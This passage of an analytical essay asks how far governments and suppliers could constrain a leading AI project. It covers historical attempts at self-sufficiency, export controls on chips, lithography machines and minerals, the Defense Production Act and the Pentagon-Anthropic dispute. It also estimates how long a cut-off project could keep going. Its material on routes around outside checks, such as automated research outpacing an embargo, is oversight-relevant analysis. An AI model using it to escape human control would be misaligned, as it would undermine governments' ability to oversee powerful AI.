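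An earlier estimate put the gain as high as 65%, but it covered years in which Japan was also importing Western technology. Bernhofen and Brown excluded those years to measure the gains from exchanging goods, and they think the effects of trade on growth were probably much larger. Output per person grew by perhaps 0.4% a year before the opening and about 1.5% a year in the late nineteenth century. Over 30 years, those rates produce rises of 13% and 56%, though Japan's political reforms also contributed to the faster growth.

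If isolation harms a country mainly by cutting it off from other people's ideas, a project whose AI does most of the world's best research would lose less from it than Japan did. But its AI researchers would still have to rediscover whatever its suppliers know and have never written down.

In December 1807, at President Thomas Jefferson's request, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, partly to make Britain stop seizing American ships and sailors. Irwin, in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005), found that the prices of the main American exports fell by 27% at home, while imported goods became about a third more expensive. He used these prices to value the lost trade, then subtracted what Americans saved by changing what they made and bought. He estimated that the embargo cost about 5% of national income, at a time when exports and shipping earned about 13%. An earlier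 version of the paper (Irwin, 2001) put the cost at 8%.

Workshops around Philadelphia began making more carpets, glass, soap and chemicals, but nearly half of American imports had been goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which the East Coast could not easily produce. An index of industrial production fell by 17% in 1808. Industries that relied on trade accounted for the whole decline, but the larger manufacturers that competed with imports hardly grew.

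*Estimating the welfare costs of autarky* (Esposito, 2020) applied the trade-loss formula to the same embargo, using an ε of 2.64 estimated from data for 1792 to 1807. Some trade continued, so the share of spending on American products rose only from 83% to 91%. The formula gives a loss of 3.6% (range 2.8% to 8.1%), close to Irwin's figure. If all imports had stopped, the formula would give a loss of about 7%.

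Britain didn't change its policy, and American opposition, especially in New England, led Congress to repeal the embargo after 14 months. The average loss was bearable, but merchants and ports suffered heavily. Both countries were mostly agricultural and already made most of what they used, so these modest losses are weak evidence about an AI company that buys nearly everything.

### Ford's steel and rubber

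Henry Ford came closer than most industrialists to making everything himself. He began building the River Rouge complex near Detroit in 1917. By the late 1920s it had its own docks, blast furnaces, steel mill, glass factory and power station, and around 100,000 people worked there at its peak. Ford also owned iron and coal mines, forests, ships and a railway. Iron ore that arrived by ship could be part of a finished car within days. The company still bought parts and materials from thousands of other firms.

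All this equipment suited one product, the Model T. When Ford replaced it in 1927, the company had to rebuild much of its machinery and stopped making cars for about six months. Its share of the American market fell from more than half in the early 1920s to about a fifth by 1940. Self-sufficiency was only part of the reason, since General Motors overtook Ford while also making many of its own parts. But an AI project would have the same problem with its equipment if it built factories for one kind of chip and its researchers then found a better design.

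Langlois (2003) argues in *The vanishing hand* that large, self-sufficient companies suited a period when markets couldn't yet coordinate supplies well enough for mass production. As markets grew, they favoured specialists again. Ford sold its steel business in 1989 and turned its parts division into a separate company, Visteon, in 2000.

Ford's attempt to grow its own rubber failed completely. British colonies produced most of the world's supply in the 1920s and limited exports to keep the price up. In 1927, Ford acquired about 10,000 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon and founded a plantation town called Fordlandia. Britain dropped its limits in 1928, years before a newly planted tree could produce any rubber. Ford planted its trees close together, and a leaf fungus that does little harm to scattered wild trees spread from one to the next. Workers rioted in 1930. A second plantation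 nearby did only a little better. Ford sold both to the Brazilian government in 1945 for about $250,000, after spending about $20 million on them. Its cars had run almost entirely on rubber from other producers.

### Germany's oil and rubber from coal

Germany had plenty of coal but little oil and no natural rubber, and a British blockade had cut off its imports during the First World War. Its chemists could make liquid fuel by combining coal with hydrogen at high pressure. The chemical company IG Farben opened the first large plant in 1927, and the Nazi government later guaranteed prices and paid for a rapid expansion. By early 1944, synthetic plants supplied about half of Germany's oil products and more than 90% of its aviation fuel. By then Germany was also making about 120,000 tonnes a year of Buna, a synthetic rubber, enough for most of its needs.

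The fuel cost several times as much as imported petrol, and the plants used large amounts of steel, coal and labour that the army and other industries also needed. IG Farben forced Auschwitz prisoners to build another Buna factory. Thousands of them died, and the factory never produced any rubber. Germany still imported oil from Romania, iron ore from Sweden, and metals such as chromium and tungsten from several other countries.

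Germany had replaced oil from distant fields with synthetic fuel from a few dozen large factories that enemy bombers could reach. The Allies began attacking the factories heavily in May 1944, and synthetic production of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tonnes in April to 5,000 tonnes in September. An AI project that brought its whole supply chain onto a few sites would be less vulnerable to suppliers refusing to sell to it, but an opponent willing to use force would need to hit fewer targets to stop it.

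Germany's programme is the best historical evidence that a determined state can replace a vital import. It took about 16 years from the first large plant, even with some of the world's best chemists. The products were also fairly simple, since synthetic petrol does the same job as ordinary petrol and, unlike advanced chips, isn't made in a new way every two years.

### Soviet chips

The Soviet Union tried to build its own semiconductor industry while the technology was changing quickly. In the early 1960s, it created a research and manufacturing centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow. Its engineers were capable and designed some chips of their own, but officials increasingly told them to copy American ones. At the end of the decade, the government chose to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360 so that it could use Western software.

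The Soviet industry made enough chips for missiles, spacecraft and many computers. But engineers who copy a chip can't start until the original exists, and while they copy it, its maker is working on the next one. Western estimates in the 1980s usually put the Soviet lag at five to ten years. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a lag that long means the leader's chips have roughly 6 to 30 times as many.

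Studying a finished chip also teaches engineers little about how to make it reliably. The Soviet Union struggled with impure chemicals, poor equipment and low yields, and relied on Western machines smuggled past export controls. East Germany, its most advanced partner in chipmaking, spent billions of marks on memory chips that cost many times the world price.

Smith's limit, the size of the market, made the problem worse. American and Japanese factories sold chips for calculators, video games and personal computers, and their engineers learned from every wafer. Soviet factories worked mainly for the military, so their engineers got much less practice. An AI project with its own chip factory would at least want many chips, but TSMC would still get more practice because it makes chips for customers around the world.

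### SpaceX's rockets

SpaceX is the strongest case for making things in-house. It was founded in 2002, reached orbit in 2008 and first flew its larger Falcon 9 rocket in 2010. It makes most of the rocket itself, including the engines, fuel tanks and flight electronics. NASA confirmed that Falcon 9 had cost about $300 million to develop, and estimated that its own usual methods would have cost nearly $4 billion. When a supplier quoted $120,000 for a part that helped steer the rocket, a SpaceX engineer built one for $3,900.

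Stigler's theory would predict this. Few companies bought rocket parts, so specialist suppliers had small orders and little competition, and many were used to government contracts that reimbursed whatever they spent. Making the parts itself also shortened the time SpaceX needed to go from a failed test to a new design, because its engineers could change an engine without renegotiating a contract.

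SpaceX still bought aluminium, carbon fibre, machine tools, electronic components and propellant. It leased launch sites from the government and depended on NASA for early revenue, including a $1.6 billion contract in 2008, when it was nearly out of money. The company replaced small, expensive suppliers and continued to buy from large, efficient industries. For an AI project, servers, power plants and buildings may offer similar savings. Advanced chips are much less promising, because TSMC and ASML already supply the whole world and improve their products quickly.

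### Britain grew by trading

Britain became the leading industrial power without becoming self-sufficient. Forethought treats Britain's industrial rise as a precedent for the United States. During that rise, Britain's largest export was cotton cloth, made entirely from imported cotton, most of it grown by enslaved people in the American South. By 1900 Britain also imported most of its wheat.

In 1861, the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that fought the Union in the American Civil War, held back cotton in the hope that Britain, which relied on it, would support them. Hundreds of thousands of British mill workers lost their jobs or much of their pay, but Britain had large stocks, found more cotton in India and Egypt, and never recognised the Confederacy.

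Britain also tried to keep its technology at home by restricting the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and soon had a working mill in Rhode Island.

A country can evidently outgrow others while depending on them, but Britain is a weak precedent for outproducing the rest of the world combined. Its share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to about 9% in 1900 and never came close to half. That eightfold gain took 400 years, with Britain growing about half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else. The United States would have to achieve the same gain in years or decades.

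### What advanced AI would change

Human skill and labour limited every one of these efforts. Ford's managers knew little about growing rubber, Soviet engineers lacked experience with manufacturing processes, and Germany ran short of workers. A project with millions of expert AI systems could assign some of them to each machine, chemical and mine. It could then divide intellectual work as finely as a large economy does, without needing a large population.

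AI might also make it easier to manage a company that does many kinds of work. Stigler thought that a company's coordination problems grow with the range of work it does, which is one reason to leave some of that work to other companies. Copies of the same AI could share information faster than human departments do. Nobody knows how much this would help, because no company has tried to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories this way.

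A project that built machines only for itself could not spread the development cost over many customers, even if it had more AI workers. Suppose a new lithography system costs $10 billion to develop. A manufacturer that sells 500 machines has to recover $20 million of that cost from each sale. A project that needed only 20 machines would spend $500 million on development for each one. AI could reduce this disadvantage by doing much of the engineering, but the project would still have to pay for prototypes, test equipment and special tools.

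Some of the delays came mainly from slow physical processes rather than a shortage of experts. A good botanist could have warned Ford about the fungus, and an AI botanist might have bred resistant trees, but the trees would still have taken years to grow. Better Soviet engineers would still have had to wait for each batch of chips. AI would help least with delays like these and most where people lacked knowledge that already existed.

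If AI were making self-sufficiency cheaper, the developers with the best AI should start buying less from other companies per dollar of revenue. Stigler used a similar ratio, the value a factory adds divided by the value of what it sells, as a rough measure of how much companies make for themselves. Anthropic's long-term purchase and lease commitments suggest it expects to rely heavily on suppliers for years. These commitments are weak evidence about what its AI could eventually replace, because a company competing with other developers will rent the chips it can get now even if it hopes to make its own later.

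## What governments can withhold, and what they have done

A leading AI project that keeps buying from other companies also depends on the governments that decide what those companies may sell. Together, governments have legal power over almost everything the project uses, from the minerals in its equipment to the land under its data centers. They use this power often, but mostly against developers in other countries.

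| Input | Who can withhold it | Main legal basis | How fast it works | Reach over a developer at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | At once for new shipments | Only its sites abroad |
| Chips rented abroad | US Commerce Department | The same law, under a November 2026 rule | 90 days for existing customers | None |
| Lithography machines | Dutch government | EU and Dutch export rules | Years, or 12–18 months if servicing stops | No leading developer is Dutch |
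| Chip fabrication | Taiwanese government | Foreign Trade Act | Weeks | No leading developer is Taiwanese |
| Critical minerals | Chinese Commerce Ministry | Export Control Law of 2020 | Months, as buyers use up their stocks | None |
| First place in a supplier's queue | US president | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Weeks | Full |
| Sites and power plants | State, local and federal agencies | Land-use and clean air laws | At once for new sites | Full |

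### Chips sold and chips rented

An American company that exports advanced AI chips needs permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can act very quickly. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits, to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Because the law covers only exports, Nvidia needs no licence to deliver chips to a data center in Indiana, and BIS can slow only an American developer's projects abroad.

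The United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, President Donald Trump made an exception for Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security then began to judge each application separately instead of refusing by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China cannot exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

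By May 2026, the bureau had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to October 25, then announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason.

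Chinese companies could also rent American chips in countries such as Malaysia without importing them. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that these rentals supply 24% of China's AI computing power. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, the historian Chris Miller puts the share at a fifth and thinks it could have reached a third in 2027.

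A BIS rule that took effect in November 2026 requires a licence for these rentals when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another listed country. BIS calculates this figure for each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Anthropic had almost 1,600 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

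The rule also covers chips that are already running. A foreign data center needs permission to start renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already have Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop them. They must also find out who ultimately owns each customer. If a data center won't share that information, its chip supplier must presume that the chips are for a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

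Miller notes that some analysts saw an advantage in letting China rent chips, because Washington could then threaten to cut off access. Washington decided to cut the supply instead, which hurts Chinese developers sooner but leaves it without that threat.

American developers may even benefit from controls on foreign ones. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, but companies headquartered in the United States only have to send monthly reports. Mint suggests that American companies could take over the chips that Chinese tenants give up, which could give the leading project more compute. An earlier Commerce Department proposal, from January 2024, would make American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers, but it would not apply to American customers.

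### Checking where a chip is

Smugglers can move AI chips fairly easily because the chips are small and valuable. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that a Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips to keep anyone from diverting them to a forbidden country.

One way to do this is to time a message. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

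Maximum distance = 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres and cannot be in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to check a chip's location.

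A location check would not have stopped the Malaysian rentals, because those chips were where the seller had sent them. It also doesn't let anyone turn a chip off. A government would gain much more power if chips needed a new permit every month to keep running, because it could stop chips a project already owned, at home or abroad. But buyers who feared this would look for other chips. Engadget reports that Chinese officials already worry about hidden vulnerabilities in H200s, which have to pass through the United States.

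### Lithography machines and Taiwanese factories

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. It blocked the first sale in 2019 under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It later required licences for the better versions of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. In October 2023, Washington itself restricted two more DUV models because they contained American parts. The Netherlands took over this licensing a year later and copied the American wording, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

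Both governments therefore claim authority over the same machines. Under American law, the United States can also control products that foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this power to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would give those two countries 150 days to match American restrictions before the United States could impose them directly.

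The Dutch government rejects the bill. Its trade minister told Bloomberg that cooperation has to be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. The Netherlands also has money at stake, since China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion.

The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold. Chinese factories run more than 300 of its DUV machines, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take a long time to hurt them. Without ASML's maintenance, yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Critics reply that Chinese engineers might take apart, modify and copy the machines.

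An AI project with its own fab would also need ASML to keep its machines working. Nothing suggests that the Dutch government has considered refusing licences for Terafab's machines.

Taiwan also requires export permits for strategic goods, and since June 2025 this has applied to shipments to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. The government must approve large foreign investments by Taiwanese companies, so it could block or delay a deal between TSMC and Terafab. The U.S. government also influences what Taiwanese factories ship. After the November rule, Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

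### China's minerals

China's Commerce Ministry controls exports of several minerals that the chip industry uses in small amounts. In December 2024, it responded to new American chip controls by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's basic gallium but mines only 36% of the world's antimony. Chinese antimony is therefore much easier to replace than Chinese gallium. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got their supplies through third countries.

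A rule that China announced in October 2025 would have helped close this route. It required foreign companies to get Beijing's permission before exporting products with more than 0.1% Chinese rare earth material, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025). It also called for case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses. China suspended this rule and the mineral ban for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce.

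China has extended its suspension of the October rules until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need ordinary licences and may not supply the American military. China also still requires licences for seven rare earths that it has controlled since April 2025.

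China's mineral controls helped persuade Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. But they would be a clumsy way to put pressure on a single AI project, because a shortage would also hurt car makers and phone companies. Pressure would be more likely to reach the project through its own government, which might make concessions to end the shortage. In November 2026, China threatened countermeasures over the new American chip rule, but extended its suspension of the mineral controls eight days after BIS announced the rule.

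### Powers over companies at home

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president the broadest power over domestic supplies. Its first title lets the government make a company accept an order and fill it before all others. The company normally has 10 to 15 working days to accept the order or give a lawful reason for refusing. The government could use this power to put its own orders at the front of Nvidia's queue, or to demand an AI developer's services.

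The US government could not use priority orders under the Defense Production Act to take chips that a developer already has. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The rest of the act needs regular renewal. Congress let most of it lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it only to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One bill, described in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), would extend the act for five more years but could limit when the president may issue priority orders.

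Officials may have considered using the act against Nvidia in November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and was then reinstated by the board. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders discussed the act as leverage to bring him back. One official said they could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects. The Pentagon denies that the discussions took place, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see them as a threat. If the report is accurate, officials saw control over chip production as a way to influence an American company, but their aim was unrelated to how any developer used AI.

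State and local governments can also hold up new sites, as Texas did in 2026, though its pause covered the whole industry.

China has gone further and kept chips from its own leading developers. After the US government cleared the H200, the Chinese government limited imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 in the quarter when its Chinese sales were $2.4 billion, the average price would have been $4,000. That is far too low, so either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or not at all, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

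China's import limits are good evidence that a government will sometimes withhold compute from its most capable companies. But Beijing wanted to build up its chip industry, and there is no sign that it was trying to change what Alibaba or ByteDance did with their AI.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US government openly tried to make Anthropic, a leading AI developer, change its policy. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February, it gave Anthropic an ultimatum and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, Associated Press, 2026) explains the Act and the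 dispute.

Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, this was the first time an American company had received that designation. Defense contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in military work, and the Pentagon has been removing it from its own systems. Other federal agencies can still use it.

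None of these measures took chips, electricity or buildings away from Anthropic, but an earlier threat could have. In February, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have military contracts and rent Anthropic much of its compute. The formal designation in March was much narrower.

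Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the first law focuses on adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the second covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how it works.

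The appeals court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but it held that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the meaning of "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

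The Pentagon mainly withheld its own business, which gave it little leverage. Even if it had paid the full $200 million in one year, that would have been about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October 2026. That revenue had grown ninefold since the start of the year, and the dispute was under way for most of that time.

The dispute also reversed the usual roles, because the Pentagon was the customer and worried that its supplier's product might refuse a task during a military operation. As the military relies more on a developer's AI, it wants more control over that developer but also loses more if the two stop working together.

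### An agreement without penalties

Four days after the appeals court ruling, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Washington could instead have tried to require companies to pass an audit before getting export licences for data centers abroad.

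The government has shown such restraint partly because it wants what the developers make. Early in 2026, Hegseth told the military to become an "AI-first" force, which would be hard to do if the government kept American developers short of chips. Washington also wants to stay ahead of China, and slowing only American developers would work against that goal.

Officials don't always agree on how to use their powers. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of its November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to one of Nvidia's customers. Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid a dispute with China.

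### When the government becomes a partner

If Washington backed one project, the president would have little reason to withhold anything from it and could use the same powers to help it. Suppose the world's operating compute grows from 16 million to 48 million H100e in a year. A developer that started with OpenAI's 1.74 million and received a quarter of the new chips through priority orders would end the year with about 9.7 million. Its share of the world total would rise from 11% to 20%, and its American rivals would get fewer new chips.

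Some domestic limits would remain. A state could refuse a permit unless federal law overrode it, a court could rule that the president had exceeded his powers, and Congress could let the Defense Production Act expire. But the federal agencies best able to restrain the project would now be trying to help it succeed.

The project would still depend on foreign governments. A US priority order binds Nvidia but not TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea, so Washington could redirect finished chips more easily than it could increase their number. The Netherlands could delay new EUV machines or stop servicing existing ones, and China could reinstate the mineral export controls it has suspended. Allied governments that refused to cooperate would risk losing American military protection, while China would risk further controls on the chips it still buys.

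The MATCH Act would weaken one of these foreign checks further. If Congress passes it and the Dutch government gives in, Washington will have shown that it can decide where ASML sells and services its machines, and the Netherlands will find it harder to refuse a project that Washington supports.

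## How long a project could continue after being cut off

A government or supplier that can withhold something from a leading AI project has leverage only if the loss harms the project before it can find a replacement. Some losses do harm within seconds, but others take a year or more to do so, and those might barely affect a project whose software improves fast enough.

### When only new chips stop

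A project with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would have 1.74 million of the world's 16 million operating H100e, or 11%. Suppose it keeps its electricity but can't buy or rent any more chips. If everyone else's compute triples over the next year, as the world's did in 2025, the project's share will fall to 3.9% even if all its chips keep working.

Some of the chips will break. The best public data on H100s come from Meta, which trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 of them and recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* converts this into one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 17.5% of a fleet would fail each year, but the count includes interruptions from all causes. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* counts only the 148 interruptions from faulty processors and the 72 from faulty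 memory, which gives about 9% a year.

Permanent losses are probably below even 9%. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois for two and a half years. Operators could clear many serious errors by resetting the chip or restarting the machine, and a typical machine was available 99.5% of the time.

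Estimates for older chips vary widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year, because chips in the American supercomputer Titan lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That average probably covers only the chips that failed, and most didn't. In the cleaned records in *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting chip failures, 4,220 of 19,319 Titan units (22%) had at least one of two main kinds of failure. If every unit had run for six years, that would be about 4% a year. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, adds that cooling made a large difference. In the coolest positions, more than 90% of Titan's chips survived six years.

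How long a project could continue also depends on whether it can repair its hardware. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of these needed the vendor to fix them. If the vendor refused and the project's own staff could fix nothing, failures at 5% a month would remove 46% of the fleet in a year.

| Assumed yearly loss of chips | H100e left after one year | Share of world compute | Efficiency gain over rivals needed to offset the cut-off |
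|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 million | 3.9% | 3-fold |
| 4% (Titan records) | 1.67 million | 3.8% | 3.1-fold |
| 9% (Meta's processor and memory faults) | 1.58 million | 3.6% | 3.3-fold |
| 30% (*GATE*) | 1.22 million | 2.8% | 4.3-fold |
| 46% (IBM's highest rate, no repairs) | 0.94 million | 2.1% | 5.6-fold |

The growth of everyone else's fleet hurts the project much more than its own broken chips do, except at the highest failure rates. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a project that can't buy newer chips has no reason to discard working ones. Goedecke notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use.

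The gains in the last column have to come on top of whatever rivals achieve. Epoch AI's best guess is that software has recently become ten times as efficient each year. If rivals match that pace, a project losing 9% of its chips would need a 33-fold gain in a year to keep its position, so its efficiency would have to double about every ten weeks. Eth and Davidson expect a developer that has fully automated its research to improve faster than that, but it is much faster than any developer has managed so far. A chip embargo would therefore work well against today's developers but might fail against one that had fully automated its research, unless its rivals had done so too.

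After two years, the project would need an 11-fold advantage in efficiency. Some of its rivals may also grow faster than the world average. A rival that started with the same number of chips as the project and quadrupled its fleet each year would have 16 times that number after two years.

### When the cloud or the power goes

More efficient software can make up for losing some chips, but not all of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a project rents equally from five such companies and its software becomes ten times more efficient each year. If one company withdraws, the project needs a 1.25-fold efficiency gain to make up the loss, which takes about five weeks. If four withdraw, it needs a fivefold gain, which takes more than eight months, and if all five withdraw,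 its research stops that day.

The five largest American owners hold 71% of the world's AI compute, so they could impose most of a cloud cut-off. The other 29% is more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but other customers already occupy most of it. A project that kept a copy of its models could restart wherever it found spare compute. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 delivered a large number of chips within weeks. Building a new data center takes up to two years, and by then the rest of the world would have nine times as much compute.

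A developer that owns its machines is harder to stop this way. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company focused purely on AI development that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. Losing power would still have stopped its work.

Losing power does less lasting damage than losing a lease, because the chips are still there when the power returns. Developers regularly save the state of a training run so that they can restart it after a fault. Epoch AI calculates that the best interval between saves for Meta was about four minutes, with each save taking 2.5 seconds. A site that lost power would lose only minutes of training if it had saved the run to permanent storage. A blackout would erase any copy held only in the memory of neighbouring chips.

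If every site lost power for a week, the project would lose a week of research while the rest of the world's compute grew by about 2%. A six-month outage would be much worse, because everyone else's compute would grow to 1.7 times its level at the start. To cause more than a short delay, outsiders would have to keep every site, including any with its own generators, without power for months.

### Chinese developers after four years of controls

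Chinese AI companies are the closest real example of developers working under a chip embargo. Since 2022, with some exceptions, they have been unable to buy the best American chips legally. According to Epoch AI, they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their best models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

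The 5% leaves out some of the chips Chinese developers use. One of the reports listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 8%. China's customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Chinese developers also rented chips abroad until the American rule of November 2026. They have therefore not been cut off from foreign chips, though their supply has been expensive and unreliable.

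Chinese developers also had less money than their American rivals. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their shortage of compute to both chip controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, about what OpenAI intended to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Even without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have owned fewer chips than American ones.

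Being cut off still does harm. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for lack of compute, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, which summarises a South China Morning Post article. Domestic chips are still a poor substitute. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes their software as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. It also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it has no foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could make for it in 2028, Epoch estimates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, so six years will not have been enough to replace the foreign suppliers.

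Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways these developers could have stayed within months of the leaders with a tenth of the compute. Inventing better algorithms is unlikely to be enough, since the richer companies also employ excellent researchers and can test more ideas. Copying published or leaked methods helps, but richer companies can copy too. Training on the output of a rival's model helps most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what one such training effort needed. Epoch guesses that this method can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one.

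A leading project could copy its rivals only after they had overtaken it, so an embargo could end its lead even if it survived as a close follower. The Chinese example also gives little evidence of how far a developer can get by improving its own software without new chips.

The chip embargo on China is also a weak test of leverage, because Washington wanted to slow Chinese AI down and never offered to restore the chips if Chinese developers changed what they did. Washington was the side that gave way, allowing some H200 sales after three years. One such concession can undo years of an embargo. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

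### Two cut-offs of materials

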